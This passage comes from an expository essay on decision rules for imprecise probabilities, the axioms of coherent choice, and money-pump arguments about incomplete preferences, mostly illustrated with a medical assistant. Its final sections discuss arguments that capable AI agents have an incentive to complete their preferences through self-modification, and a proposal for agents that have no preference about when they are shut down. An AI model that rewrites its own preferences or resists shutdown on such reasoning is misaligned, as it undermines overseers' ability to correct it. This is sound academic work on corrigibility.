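To use the result, an observer has to know the agent's utilities and see every option it accepts. The observer also needs many menus, because each of these tests for only one probability. A menu like the one with a sure 0.6 is more practical because it tests for a range at once, but it cannot show which probability in that range the agent allows.

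A gap like the one between 0.25 and 0.75 can affect a patient's treatment, as an example from Seidenfeld and colleagues shows. Two medical experts disagree about whether a patient has an allergy and about whether it will be sunny, but both think the two are unrelated. One puts the chance of an allergy at 40 percent and of sunshine at 20 percent, while the other puts them at 60 and 80 percent. Treatment T1 works only if the patient has no allergy, and T2 works only if the patient has one. T3 is a strange policy of using T1 if it is cloudy and T2 if it is sunny, for a small fee of 0.01.

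| Probabilities | T1 | T2 | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Expert 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Average of the two | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Neither expert would choose T3, but it is the best option under the average of their probabilities. Averaging makes allergy and sunshine look related, since the chance of allergy becomes 50 percent overall and 56 percent if it is sunny. Under E-admissibility, an agent rejects T3 if it considers only the two experts' opinions, but accepts it if it also considers every average of them.

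Isaac Levi, who developed E-admissibility, requires the set to be convex, and so do Walley's version of maximality and the standard version of Gamma-maximin. Seidenfeld and colleagues drop the requirement, which seems right here, because averaging the experts' probabilities introduces a belief that both experts reject. Dropping it would not help an agent that uses maximality, which would still accept T3 because neither T1 nor T2 beats T3 under both experts' probabilities.

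### Sets that are not closed

A set of probabilities can also lack part of its boundary. This happens when the set comes from a strict judgment, such as "state 2 is more than 40 percent likely".

Gamma-maximin handles such a judgment badly. Suppose p can be any value greater than 0.4 and at most 0.75. Then f has a higher expected utility than h under every probability in the set. But f's expected utility can be arbitrarily close to 0.4, so its lower limit equals the sure 0.4 from h, and the agent ranks the two options as equal. Schervish and colleagues conclude that Gamma-maximin respects unanimous comparisons only if the set is closed.

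Maximality and E-admissibility both reject h in this case. Schervish and colleagues show that the agreement Walley proved extends to open sets of probabilities, which exclude their whole boundary, provided the menu consists of all mixtures of finitely many options. If a set contains only part of its boundary, the rules can disagree even when the agent can randomise freely.

Schervish and colleagues give an example with three states. Option a has a utility of 0.2 in every state, option b has a utility of 1 in state 1 and 0 otherwise, and option c has utilities of −1.8, 1.2 and 0.2 in states 1, 2 and 3. If the states have probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, all three options have an expected utility of 0.2. They construct a convex set of probability distributions with this one on its edge, such that c is not best anywhere else in the set. An agent using E-admissibility accepts c if the set includes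 this distribution and rejects c if it doesn't.

An agent using maximality accepts c in both cases. For any mixture of a and b, c does at least as well at some probabilities near the missing point, so no single mixture beats c throughout the set. Because maximality compares options only in pairs, it gives the same result whether or not the set includes the point.

No experiment is likely to detect one missing probability, since a tiny change in the payoffs would hide it. The example still matters for the theory because it shows that allowing coin tosses does not always reduce E-admissibility to comparisons between two options at a time, even though it did for f, g and h.

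### The case for each rule

All three rules protect an agent from sure loss, so this protection is no reason to prefer one rule over another. A bet is favourable if, when the agent can either take it or not bet, the rule permits only taking it. Schervish and colleagues show that under all three rules, no finite collection of favourable bets can lose in every state. If a collection did, its total expected value would be negative under every probability. At least one of its bets would then have a negative expected value under some probability in the set, so that bet would not be favourable.

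Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) begin their case for Gamma-maximin in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* with a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Two urns each contain 100 balls, all red or black. Urn A has 50 of each, and the mix in urn B is unknown. A person names an urn and a colour, and wins $100 if a ball drawn from that urn has that colour. People typically do not care which colour they bet on but prefer urn A for either colour. No single probability fits these preferences, because red and black in urn B would both have to be less than 50 percent likely.

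Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that the person knows too little about urn B to settle on one probability, so considers several and judges each bet by its lowest expected utility. They prove that preferences have this form exactly when they satisfy a short list of conditions, two of which are distinctive:

- **Certainty-independence**: the independence condition has to hold only for mixtures with a sure payoff.
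- **Uncertainty aversion**: a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either.

Both conditions allow a preference for hedging. Tossing a fair coin to choose between a bet on red and a bet on black from urn B gives a 50 percent chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so a cautious person may prefer it to either bet alone. For the same reason, the agent using Gamma-maximin values f and g at 0.25 each but values the coin toss between them at 0.5.

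The theorem identifies the behavior that corresponds to the rule, but it does not show that agents should be so cautious. An agent using Gamma-maximin would choose h over an option whose expected utility could be anywhere from 0.39 to 100. Critics also object that the rule violates standard independence and causes problems in some sequences of choices.

Walley advocated maximality, although Cailloux and Destercke trace the rule back to Aumann's 1962 paper. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) explains Walley's idea of preference in terms of prices. An agent prefers x to y if it would pay to swap y for x. With a set of probabilities, it would pay only if the swap has a positive expected value under all of them. Swapping h for f has an expected value between −0.15 and 0.35, so the agent would not pay for it. The same goes for g. Walley's agent keeps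 h on the list because it would not pay to swap h for anything else on the menu.

Bradley (2015), in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, also argues for maximality over E-admissibility. Maximality satisfies expansion, which Bradley considers a reasonable demand, and Bradley finds it odd to reject an option because of mixtures that are not on the menu. On Bradley's view, a choice rule for imprecise beliefs may only be able to identify what to avoid. Accepting h would then mean only that the agent has found no decisive fault in it, not that h is a good choice.

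The objection about mixtures has some force against anyone who rejects h only because of the coin toss. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, gives an argument that does not depend on the coin toss. An agent knows nothing about which of two states is true, so its set contains every probability from 0 to 1. It can bet on either state or decline to bet. In one version of the problem, each bet wins $55 if its state is true and loses $45 otherwise. In another, each bet wins $45 or loses $55.

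When the prize is $55, at least one of the bets has a positive expected value under every probability, so declining is never best. When the prize is $45, both bets have a negative expected value for probabilities between 45 and 55 percent, so declining is best in that range. An agent using E-admissibility is therefore willing to decline only in the $45 version. An agent using maximality considers all three options acceptable in both versions, because no option beats another in a pairwise comparison. Levi objects that maximality ignores relevant information about the size of the expected gains and losses.

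Bradley's point about expansion does not answer this. The agent in the $55 version can be unsure which bet to take and still be sure that declining is not the best choice. This reasoning is most convincing when the agent has one correct probability but has not been able to work it out. Levi calls such a probability imprecise, and calls probabilities indeterminate when the agent has considered the matter and regards several as permissible to use. For indeterminate probabilities, Levi compares accepting an option that is best under none of them to believing something one has already ruled out. This comparison is less persuasive because Walley's followers do not agree that an acceptable option must be best under some probability in the set.

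Walley replies to the problem of mixtures by treating each menu as if it contained every mixture of its options, which makes the two rules agree. Levi answers that such menus are the exception, and that if all menus were like this, nobody could face a choice between just two options. In *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018) offer a compromise criterion that lets the user set how far an acceptable option may depart from E-admissibility.

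Levi allows caution only for choosing among E-admissible options. For example, an agent might pick the one with the highest minimum expected utility. From {f, h}, where both options are E-admissible, it would pick h. From {f, g, h}, it may pick f or g, because h is no longer E-admissible. Option f is acceptable in the triple but not in the pair, which violates contraction. Levi accepts this violation and attributes it to the lack of a complete ranking. An evaluator who saw only the final picks would probably call the agent irrational for preferring h to f until g is added, even though each pick is best under some probability in the same set.

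### When the choice of rule matters

If the menu has only two options, maximality and E-admissibility agree, so the practical question is whether to use Gamma-maximin. With three or more options and no way to randomise, the choice between maximality and E-admissibility also matters, though the difference in payoff may be small. Troffaes works through six bets on a coin whose probability of heads is between 28 and 70 percent. Gamma-maximin allows only a sure payment of 2.35, E-admissibility allows three other bets, and maximality allows all four. A random choice between two of the other three bets has an expected payoff of 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails, so an agent that takes the sure payment gives up 0.05. In the f, g and h example, the corresponding loss is 0.1 on an option worth 0.4.

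The rules also respond differently to evidence. As Troffaes points out, the list of acceptable options under maximality or E-admissibility can only shrink as the set of probabilities shrinks. A long list is therefore a sign that the agent knows little. Under Gamma-maximin, the agent usually accepts a single option even when it knows nothing, so its choice doesn't show how little it knows. An assistant that prepares a shortlist for a doctor therefore has reason to use maximality or E-admissibility. *Skeptical inferences in multi-label ranking with sets of probabilities* (2022) notes that both are certain to include the best prediction if the true distribution is in the set.

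A system that has to act immediately needs one answer. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, tested a version of Gamma-maximin on a simulated driving task. A short route through three hazardous cells had a better average reward than a safe detour but ended in a crash on about 27 percent of drives. The agents planned from a fixed dataset that sometimes contained few observations of the hazards. One agent was designed to avoid very bad outcomes but used a single estimate of the crash risk. If the data contained no crashes, it estimated the risk as zero and took the short route. Another agent, equally averse to bad outcomes, used a set of crash probabilities and never crashed, regardless of how many observations it had.

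Some of that safety came from the aversion to bad outcomes, which was enough to rule out the short route once the risk was well known. While data were scarce, the agent also needed the set of probabilities to avoid that route. Maximality or E-admissibility applied to average reward would probably have left both routes acceptable at that stage, because each route is best under some probability if the crash risk might be close to zero or very high. The agent would then need a further reason to take the detour. Löhr and colleagues also tested their method on medical images of varying quality. Its worst losses matched or improved on those of the other methods at every level of image corruption, but its average performance was slightly lower when the images were clear.

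Developers can use different rules for different purposes. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) lists all three as ways to act on a classifier's set of probabilities. The choice may depend on computing time. For ten options, Troffaes's method for maximality requires 90 pairwise calculations, while E-admissibility requires solving ten optimisation problems, each with more constraints. When the options are all the possible rankings of a set of labels, there are too many to compare in pairs, since even ten labels have about 3.6 million rankings. Troffaes suggests first discarding any option whose highest expected utility is below the lowest expected utility of some other option. Such options are neither maximal nor E-admissible, and finding them takes only two calculations per option.

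## Axioms for coherent set-valued choice

Gamma-maximin, maximality and E-admissibility all derive choices from a set of probabilities. Axioms allow the reverse inference. They are conditions on choices alone, and if an agent's choices satisfy them, a theorem guarantees that some set of probabilities and utilities would produce those choices. Seidenfeld and colleagues published such a system for coherent choice in 2010. One of its axioms, which concerns mixtures, accounts for the difference between maximality and E-admissibility.

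### The axioms

In this system, an option gives a lottery over prizes in each of finitely many states. The best prize has a utility of 1 and the worst has a utility of 0. Menus can be infinite but must contain their limit points, because otherwise a menu might have no best option. For example, if a menu contains every payment below £1, each payment is worse than another on the menu.

Let R(T) be the set of options that the agent rejects from menu T. The notation S ≺ T means that the agent rejects everything in S when it chooses from S and T combined. If S and T each contain only one option, ≺ is ordinary strict preference.

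- **Contraction**, restated for rejected options: if X ⊆ R(S) and S ⊆ T, then X ⊆ R(T). An agent that breaks this might reject surgery until the hospital also offers physiotherapy, and then accept surgery.
- **Aizerman's condition**, restated in the same way: if X ⊆ R(T) and Y ⊆ X, then X \ Y ⊆ R(T \ Y), with any missing limit points put back. An agent that breaks this might reject both surgery and physiotherapy, but accept surgery once physiotherapy is unavailable.
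- **Independence**: mixing everything on two menus with the same further option o, in the same proportion, does not change how the menus compare. For 0 < α ≤ 1, S ≺ T if and only if αS ⊕ (1 − α)o ≺ αT ⊕ (1 − α)o. An agent that breaks this lets an outcome it might receive either way affect its choice between two others.
- **Mixtures**: if the agent rejects an option when every mixture of the menu is available, it also rejects the option when none is. Writing H(T) for the menu with all its mixtures, if o ∈ T and o ∈ R(H(T)), then o ∈ R(T). An agent that breaks this accepts an option that it would reject if it could toss a coin between the others.
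- **Continuity**: a preference that holds all the way along a sequence of menus does not reverse in the limit. Suppose Sₙ converges to S, Tₙ converges to T, and Sₙ ≺ Tₙ for every n. If T ≺ N, then S ≺ N, and if N ≺ S, then N ≺ T. An agent that breaks this reverses its preference abruptly when a tiny advantage disappears.
- **Dominance**: suppose x gives at least as high a chance of the best prize as y in every state, and a is a different option. If x ∈ T and a ∈ R(T ∪ {y}), then a ∈ R(T). If y ∈ T and a ∈ R(T), then a ∈ R((T \ {y}) ∪ {x}). An agent that breaks this might reject surgery when medication is available, but accept surgery after the medication improves.

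Gamma-maximin violates independence, as the earlier example with options f, g and h shows. The agent chooses h over f because h's lowest expected utility is 0.4 and f's is 0.25. Now suppose the agent must choose before a fair coin toss, and receives its chosen option on heads and g on tails. Choosing f gives an expected utility of 0.5 under every probability in the set, while choosing h gives between 0.325 and 0.575, so the agent chooses f. If it chose after seeing heads, it would choose h, although the coin has nothing to do with the value of either option.

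Maximality satisfies independence but breaks the mixture axiom, since it accepts h from {f, g, h} but rejects h once the coin toss between f and g is added. Gamma-maximin breaks the mixture axiom in the same way. E-admissibility satisfies it, because if h is best under some probability, no mixture of the other options does better under that probability, since a mixture's expected utility is a weighted average of the expected utilities of its parts.

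An agent can satisfy the other axioms but violate continuity if it uses one consideration only to break ties in another. Suppose it compares treatments by the chance of survival and considers comfort only when the chances are equal. It prefers an uncomfortable treatment with any chance above 50 percent, however close, to a comfortable one with a 50 percent chance. When both chances are exactly 50 percent, it prefers the comfortable treatment. Now add a moderately comfortable treatment, also with a 50 percent chance. The agent prefers this to the uncomfortable treatment at 50 percent, so continuity requires it to prefer the moderately comfortable treatment to the comfortable one as well, but it prefers the comfortable one.

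### What the axioms guarantee

Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that every coherent agent satisfies all of these axioms. A coherent agent rejects an option only if something on the menu has higher expected utility under each probability and utility pair in its set, so we can check the axioms one pair at a time. For continuity, suppose the best option in Tₙ has a higher expected utility than the best in Sₙ for every n. In the limit, the best option in T is at least as good as the best in S, so anything better than every option in T is also better than every option in S.

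Conversely, when utilities are fixed, an agent that satisfies the axioms accepts only options that are best on their menu under some probability. If no probability makes an option best, Pearce's theorem guarantees that some mixture of the options on the menu beats it. The agent would reject the option if that mixture were available, so the mixture axiom requires the agent to reject it even when the mixture is unavailable.

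This still allows each choice to require its own probability, which the agent ignores on other menus. Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore look for probabilities such that, on any menu, the agent accepts whatever is best under them. They cannot always find such probabilities with ordinary utilities. They prove that, for options with at least three prizes, some set of probabilities paired with "almost state-independent" utilities represents the agent's choices.

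A utility is state-independent if each prize is worth the same in every state. The utility of money might depend on the state if the agent needs money more when ill. A set of probability-utility pairs is almost state-independent if, for any tolerance ε > 0, it includes a pair whose utility for each prize varies by at most ε across states with a total probability of at least 1 − ε. If ε is 0.01, for example, each prize's utility varies by at most 0.01 across states that are together at least 99 percent likely, but it can be very different in the remaining states. The set may contain closer and closer approximations to state-independence but no pair that is exactly state-independent.

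The axioms are not quite equivalent to coherence because some sets of probabilities contain none of their boundary points. Seidenfeld and colleagues show that ordinary state-independent utilities are enough if certain sets of probabilities, one for each accepted option on each menu, each contain at least one boundary point.

### Knowing that something is better

Each of the 2010 axioms needs its own defence. In *A Desirability-Based Axiomatisation for Coherent Choice Functions*, De Bock and de Cooman (2018) instead derive their axioms from an account of what it means to reject an option. They describe options by their payoffs in each state and call an option desirable if the agent strictly prefers it to receiving nothing.

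Preferring f to h then means finding the swap f − h, which pays the difference between their payoffs, desirable. This swap gains 0.6 in state 2 and loses 0.4 in state 1, while g − h gains 0.6 in state 1 and loses 0.4 in state 2. If the agent rejects h from {f, g, h}, it asserts that at least one of these swaps is desirable without having to specify which.

A *desirable option set* is a set that contains at least one desirable option. An agent's choices correspond to a collection K of such sets. De Bock and De Cooman give five rules for K:

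1. The set {0} is not in K, because receiving nothing is no better than receiving nothing.
2. If a set is in K, it remains in K after 0 is taken out.
3. If an option is certain to gain something, the set containing only that option is in K.
4. If a set is in K, so is any larger set that contains it.
5. If A₁ and A₂ are in K, choose a combination λu + μv for every u in A₁ and v in A₂, with weights that are not negative and not both zero. The set of these combinations is in K.

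The fifth rule is justified because at least one option in A₁ and one in A₂ are desirable, and so is any positive combination of those two. The agent may not know which two they are, but it has included a combination for every possible pair.

For example, suppose a new option k pays 1.2 in state 2 and loses 0.1 in state 1. The agent rejects h from {f, g, h} and rejects f from {f, h, k}. From the first rejection, f − h or g − h is desirable. From the second, h − f or k − f is desirable. We can combine these two statements using the fifth rule:

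| Swap from the first statement | Swap from the second statement | Combination |
|---|---|---|
| f − h | h − f | Add them: 0 |
| f − h | k − f | Add them: k − h |
| g − h | h − f | Keep only the first: g − h |
| g − h | k − f | Keep only the first: g − h |

The set {0, k − h, g − h} is therefore in K, and {k − h, g − h} is too, by the second rule. So k or g is better than h, and the agent must reject h from {g, h, k}. It can conclude this without knowing which of f, g and k are better than h. Contraction and Aizerman's condition together give the same result, and both follow from the five rules.

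An agent usually starts with only a few such judgments. De Bock and de Cooman give a procedure for finding everything that follows from them, called the natural extension. The procedure also detects inconsistency. Suppose an agent accepts only h from {f, h} and only h from {g, h}, but rejects h from {f, g, h}. Its pairwise choices make h − f and h − g desirable, while its choice from the triple makes at least one of f − h and g − h desirable. Adding either of the last two swaps to its reverse gives 0, so the rules would put {0} in K, which the first rule forbids.

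### Why a representation by pairwise orders does not make pairs sufficient

De Bock and De Cooman prove that a collection K satisfies the five rules exactly when it is an intersection of collections built from pairwise preferences:

K = ⋂ {K_D : D ∈ 𝒟}, for some non-empty 𝒟.

Each D is a set of desirable options, equivalent to one strict preference order that may be incomplete. K_D consists of every set that contains at least one member of D. Because K is the intersection of the sets K_D, the agent asserts only what holds under every order in its collection. It rejects an option if every order ranks something on the menu above it, and otherwise accepts it.

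Pairwise questions are still not enough, because they reveal only the preferences that all the orders share. For example, the earlier orderings x, z, y and y, z, x agree on no pair, but each ranks some option above z. An agent with these orderings rejects z from the full menu, although it accepts z in every pair that includes it.

The theorem therefore describes how an agent's choices could arise, but we cannot recover the orders from pairwise data. De Bock and De Cooman warn against confusing the closed, convex set of probabilities that can often summarise an agent's pairwise preferences with the set of probabilities that can represent the same agent's choices from larger menus. The two sets usually differ.

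### From preference orders to probabilities

The orders in the theorem need not come from probabilities. Stronger conditions narrow them down.

*Totality* requires that for any swap other than 0, either the swap or its reverse is desirable. The orders then rank every pair of distinct options. De Bock and De Cooman consider this requirement very strong, and ordinary expected utility violates it. A fair bet and its reverse both have an expected value of 0, so neither is desirable, but totality requires the agent to prefer one of them to not betting.

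The *mixing* condition is the mixture axiom restated for desirable option sets. If an option set A, together with some positive combinations of its members, contains a desirable option, then A itself contains one. With finitely many states, the condition leads to a set of lexicographic probability systems, each of which is a list of probability distributions. The agent uses the second distribution only to break ties under the first, the third to break any remaining ties, and so on. Every total order also satisfies the mixing condition.

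The *Archimedean* condition excludes tie-breaking of this kind, much as continuity does. In the 2019 version, if a set contains a desirable option, it must still contain one after some small fee is subtracted from every option. De Bock (2020) argues in *Archimedean Choice Functions* that this is too strong. Suppose an agent believes only that a coin is unfair. Then, at even odds, either a bet on heads or a bet on tails must be desirable. But the bias could be arbitrarily small, so no fee is small enough to guarantee that one of the bets stays desirable.

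De Bock's weaker condition allows the agent to believe that a suitable fee exists for each set without knowing what it is. To apply the condition, we consider every possible way of assigning a fee to each set in K and work out what follows from each assignment. Whatever follows from all of them must be in K. Under this condition, the set of probabilities no longer has to include its boundary.

The Archimedean condition alone still allows an agent to have several sets of probabilities and accept an option if it passes the maximality test for at least one of them. This rule reduces to maximality when there is only one set, and to E-admissibility when each set contains a single probability.

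A further condition is that an option is acceptable in a menu exactly when it is acceptable in a pairwise choice against each other option in that menu. *Lexicographic Choice Functions* (Van Camp, de Cooman and Miranda, 2017) combines this condition with the mixture axiom and shows that a single lexicographic system then represents the agent's choices. De Bock combines the pairwise condition with the Archimedean condition.

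| Conditions added to the five rules | What represents the choices |
|---|---|
| None | A set of strict preference orders, possibly incomplete |
| Totality | A set of strict total orders |
| Mixing | A set of lexicographic probability systems |
| Mixing, and pairs determine larger menus | One lexicographic probability system |
| Archimedean and mixing | A set of probabilities, used through E-admissibility |
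| Archimedean, and pairs determine larger menus | A set of probabilities, used through maximality |
| Archimedean and mixing, and pairs determine larger menus | One probability |

The last three rows are De Bock's results for finite menus. They imply that an Archimedean agent with imprecise probabilities cannot both obey the mixture axiom and have choices that pairwise questions fully reveal. Pairwise data can therefore be sufficient for such an agent only if rationality does not require the mixture axiom.

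### Mixtures that the agent cannot use

A medical AI assistant may be able to generate a random number but not be allowed to use it to choose a patient's treatment. The coin toss between f and g is then not on its menu. The mixture axiom still requires it to reject h, because it would reject h if the coin toss were available.

This is an unusual demand, because removing an acceptable option often makes a rejected one acceptable, as when treatment A becomes acceptable again once the improved A+ is gone. The usual defence is that mixtures are a special case, because under any single probability a mixture is never better than the best of its parts. If the coin toss is better than h, then f or g must be better than h too. But an agent with an incomplete preference order can find it desirable to swap h for the coin toss, which gains 0.1 in every state, without finding it desirable to swap h for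 f or for g. De Bock and De Cooman's five rules allow this. Van Camp and colleagues also leave the mixture axiom out of their definition of coherence, because it conflicts with maximality. They acknowledge that their remaining axioms no longer guarantee that a set of simple models represents the agent's choices.

*On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld* (De Bock and de Cooman, 2021) examines an argument for restoring the axiom. Seidenfeld holds that if one event is irrelevant to another, it is unreasonable to pay to let the first decide between options that depend only on the second. Suppose the assistant could pay 0.01 to have a fair coin choose between f and g. This has an expected utility of 0.49 whatever the probability of state 2. An agent using E-admissibility refuses, because under every probability at least one of f and g has an expected utility of 0.5 or more. An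 agent using maximality may accept, because neither f nor g has an expected utility above 0.49 under every probability in the set.

De Bock and de Cooman consider an agent that satisfies the five rules and De Bock's Archimedean condition, and would bet on either side of the coin at some positive rate. They prove that if the agent always refuses to pay to choose by coin toss between options that depend only on the infection, its choices between those options must satisfy the mixture axiom. It must therefore use E-admissibility for them, even on menus where no coin toss is available. Their example is a coin flip in Ghent and whether Seidenfeld will have pickled herring for breakfast, and believing that the two are unrelated hardly seems to commit anyone to a particular decision rule.

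They suspect the weak point is the step from "unrelated" to "never worth paying for". If the agent cannot compare f with g, they ask, why must it consider one of them better than the coin toss with a fee? The doubt seems justified. The coin provides no information about the infection, but tossing it provides a hedge by making the expected utility the same in both states. An agent might pay for the hedge while accepting that the coin is irrelevant. Requiring the agent always to refuse assumes that f or g is better than the hedge, which is close to what the argument is meant to establish.

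A more direct argument for rejecting h is that it is not best under any probability the agent allows. This is not decisive by itself, because a similar argument about states would reject options that an agent can be right to choose. Suppose h paid a sure 0.6. In each state, f or g would pay 1, so h would not be best in either, but an agent that considered the states equally likely would be right to choose it. The argument therefore needs a reason why failing to be best under any probability counts against h when failing to be best in any state does not.

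Although weighing the states can favour a sure 0.6, weighing the probabilities cannot favour a sure 0.4, because any weighted average of probabilities is itself a probability, and under every probability f or g is worth at least 0.5. To defend choosing h, the agent would have to give extra weight to the worst case, as Gamma-maximin does in violation of independence, or say only that it has found no single alternative that is clearly better.

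Whether the second answer is good enough depends on what the set of probabilities represents. If the assistant relies on two physicians who put the chance of state 2 at 25 and 75 percent, both would reject h, one in favour of g and the other in favour of f, so the assistant should reject h even if it cannot toss a coin. If the range from 25 to 75 percent only summarises which swaps the assistant is willing to make, it has no such verdicts, and accepting h does not contradict any of its judgements.

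## Whether incomplete preferences lead to losses over a sequence of choices

An agent with incomplete preferences can choose acceptably from every set of options it faces and still end up worse off than it needed to be, because each choice affects which options are available later. Some researchers conclude that any capable agent would have to complete its preferences. Whether they are right depends largely on whether an agent may take into account the options it has already turned down.

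### The standard money pump

Let A− be a version of treatment A that adds 19.5 years of life instead of 20. The assistant prefers A to A−, but it cannot rank treatment B against either, because u₁ ranks B last of the three and u₂ ranks it first.

The assistant starts with A and knows in advance that it will have two opportunities to trade:

1. It may swap A for B.
2. If it has B, it may swap B for A−.

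Its preferences allow both swaps, but together they leave it with A− when it could have kept A.

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) distinguishes being permitted to take a loss from being forced into one. A money pump is forcing if a rational agent has to go along with it at every step. The pump here is non-forcing, because the assistant could refuse either swap without acting against its preferences. Gustafsson adds that it would be a poor scheme for an exploiter, who might end up only trading B for A.

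Cyclic preferences are more dangerous. Suppose an agent prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. It starts with x and knows it will be offered x−, y and z in turn until it accepts one. It considers x− slightly worse than x but still better than y. The agent can see that it would accept z at the last offer, because it prefers z to x. It would therefore accept y at the second offer, because it prefers y to z. So it accepts x− at the first offer, because it prefers x− to y. It could have kept x by refusing all three offers, but at each step it strictly prefers to accept.

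The difference matters for a well-known argument about advanced AI. Its proponents say that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk following a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. They call expected utility maximisers "coherent", so coherence in their sense requires complete preferences. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, checked the theorems they cite and found that none supports the claim. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not concern dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences from the start.

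Thornley also proposes a policy of never choosing an option that is strictly worse than one already turned down, which blocks the money pump. An assistant that has swapped A for B then refuses A−, because A− is strictly worse than A. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences, since it does not prefer A− to B.

The policy never requires an agent to act against a strict preference if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the policy did require this of an agent that has turned down A and now has to choose between v and w. The policy rules out v because v is worse than A, but the agent prefers v to w. By transitivity, w is also worse than A. An agent that looked ahead would not have given up A to choose between two worse options.

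### Whether past options should count

Gustafsson rejects policies of this kind. On this view, a choice should depend only on the agent's preferences between the options it can still reach, a principle that Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability. Once the assistant has B, it can no longer get A, so swapping B for A− is permissible. The mistake must then be the first swap, which a rational agent would avoid because it might lead to something worse than A and cannot lead to anything the agent prefers to A.

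Gustafsson then gives a case in which this caution works against the agent. Let A−− add 19.4 years at 70 percent quality, and let B− add 14.5 years at 90 percent. The assistant has A and will receive up to four offers, which stop once it accepts one.

| Offer | If it accepts | If it declines | Cautious choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A− | Goes to offer 2 | Accept |
| 2 | A−− | Goes to offer 3 | Either |
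| 3 | B | Goes to offer 4 | Accept |
| 4 | B− | Keeps A | Either |

The reasoning runs backwards from the last offer. There, the assistant must choose between B− and A, which it cannot rank, so it might choose either. At offer 3 it therefore accepts B, because declining could leave it with B−, which is worse, and could not lead to anything it prefers to B. Offer 2 is then a choice between A−− and B, which it also cannot rank. At offer 1 it accepts A−, because declining could leave it with A−− and could not lead to anything it prefers to A−. This forcing pump therefore leaves the assistant with A−, although it could have kept A by declining every offer.

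An agent with Thornley's policy does not need this caution. If it has declined A−, it will not take A−−, and if it has declined B, it will not take B−. It can safely decline all four offers.

The argument for completeness therefore depends on the claim that past options should not count. The comparison with sunk costs seems weak. Honouring a sunk cost is a mistake when it leads someone to choose what they like less, but Thornley's policy only affects choices between options that the agent does not rank. In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley uses a puzzle about choosing between a scuba holiday and a safari to defend incomplete preferences. He argues that agents who have them can choose rationally over time if what they may do depends on their preferences in a subtler way than theorists usually assume.

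Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, while Thornley asks what advanced AI systems will be like. Even if the policy has no deeper justification, a system could still follow it and would then avoid these losses.

### Missing out on gains

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that incomplete preferences have another disadvantage. Wentworth had earlier thought that such preferences need not lead to dominated strategies, but changed his mind after an argument from the AI researcher Nate Soares.

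In the main example, John and David share a pizza and will receive several random offers to replace it with another. They accept an offer only if both prefer the new topping. Together they act like one agent with two utility functions.

| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with each. John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. They may therefore be stuck with mushroom even when they could have reached pepperoni by switching to anchovy first. The treatments A, A+ and B have the same structure, with B in the place of anchovy.

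A contract would help both John and David. With some probability, John gives up his veto on moves from mushroom to anchovy, and with another, David gives up his veto on moves from anchovy to pepperoni. They set the two probabilities so that they get anchovy as often as before. Suppose without the contract they would get mushroom 40 times in 100, anchovy 30 times and pepperoni 30 times. If the contract changes ten of the mushroom outcomes to anchovy and ten of the anchovy outcomes to pepperoni, the numbers become 30, 30 and 40. David's average utility rises from 1.9 to 2.0, and John's rises from 2.0 to 2.1.

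Wentworth and Lorell claim that a gain of this kind is possible whenever an agent prefers one option to another and cannot rank a third against either. Without such a trio, a single utility function can represent the agent's preferences. They conclude that agents with incomplete preferences have an incentive to complete them through contracts, commitments or self-modification.

They also point out weaknesses in the argument. It assumes that John and David think about the future when they sign the contract but ignore it when they trade. It also requires them to agree on how likely each offer is.

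In a reply to the essay, Thornley blames the loss on this short-sighted use of vetoes. An agent could instead follow what Thornley calls the Caprice Rule, named after a similar rule by the philosopher Brian Weatherson. Such an agent rejects a sequence of trades if another available sequence ends in something at least as good on every utility function and better on at least one, and it chooses freely among the rest. If it knows that it can get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, it will not stay with mushroom, so it has nothing to gain from the contract.

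Thornley argues that losing out over a sequence of trades gives an agent no reason to complete its preferences. An agent that foresees the trades can avoid the loss with its preferences still incomplete, and one that does not foresee them will not know that it has missed anything.

A designer or a training process might look ahead on behalf of a short-sighted agent and give it complete preferences. Thornley accepts that this can be worthwhile, but not always. Suppose an agent will choose between A and B, and that A+ and B+ are slightly better versions of each. There is a 50 percent chance that choosing B would lead to A+, and a 50 percent chance that choosing A would lead to B+. Whichever option the agent picks, it has a 50 percent chance of missing a better version of that option, so fixing its choice in advance does not change the risk. If the chances are instead 60 percent for A+ and 40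 percent for B+, always picking B reduces the risk to 40 percent, but only foresight can eliminate it.

Wentworth answered that an agent that plans ahead may still not know which trades it will get. Thornley responded by treating the uncertain trade as a lottery, which works for the assistant. Suppose it can swap A for B now, and there is some chance that it can later swap B for A+. Its plan would be to make the first swap and take A+ if it can. On u₂, this plan is better than keeping A whatever the chance. On u₁, the first swap loses 0.5 and the second would gain 1.2, so the plan is better if the chance is above about 42 percent. The assistant therefore prefers the plan at 50 percent, but at 30 percent it cannot rank the plan against keeping A, and neither choice is a mistake.

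This answers Wentworth for agents that can estimate the chances. Real systems may face too many possible trades to plan for, and a simple commitment could then work better than trying to calculate.

### Petersen's rule

The question matters to AI designers because Thornley has proposed building agents with no preference about when they are shut down, which requires their preferences to stay incomplete. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) therefore looked for general conditions under which such agents avoid dominated plans.

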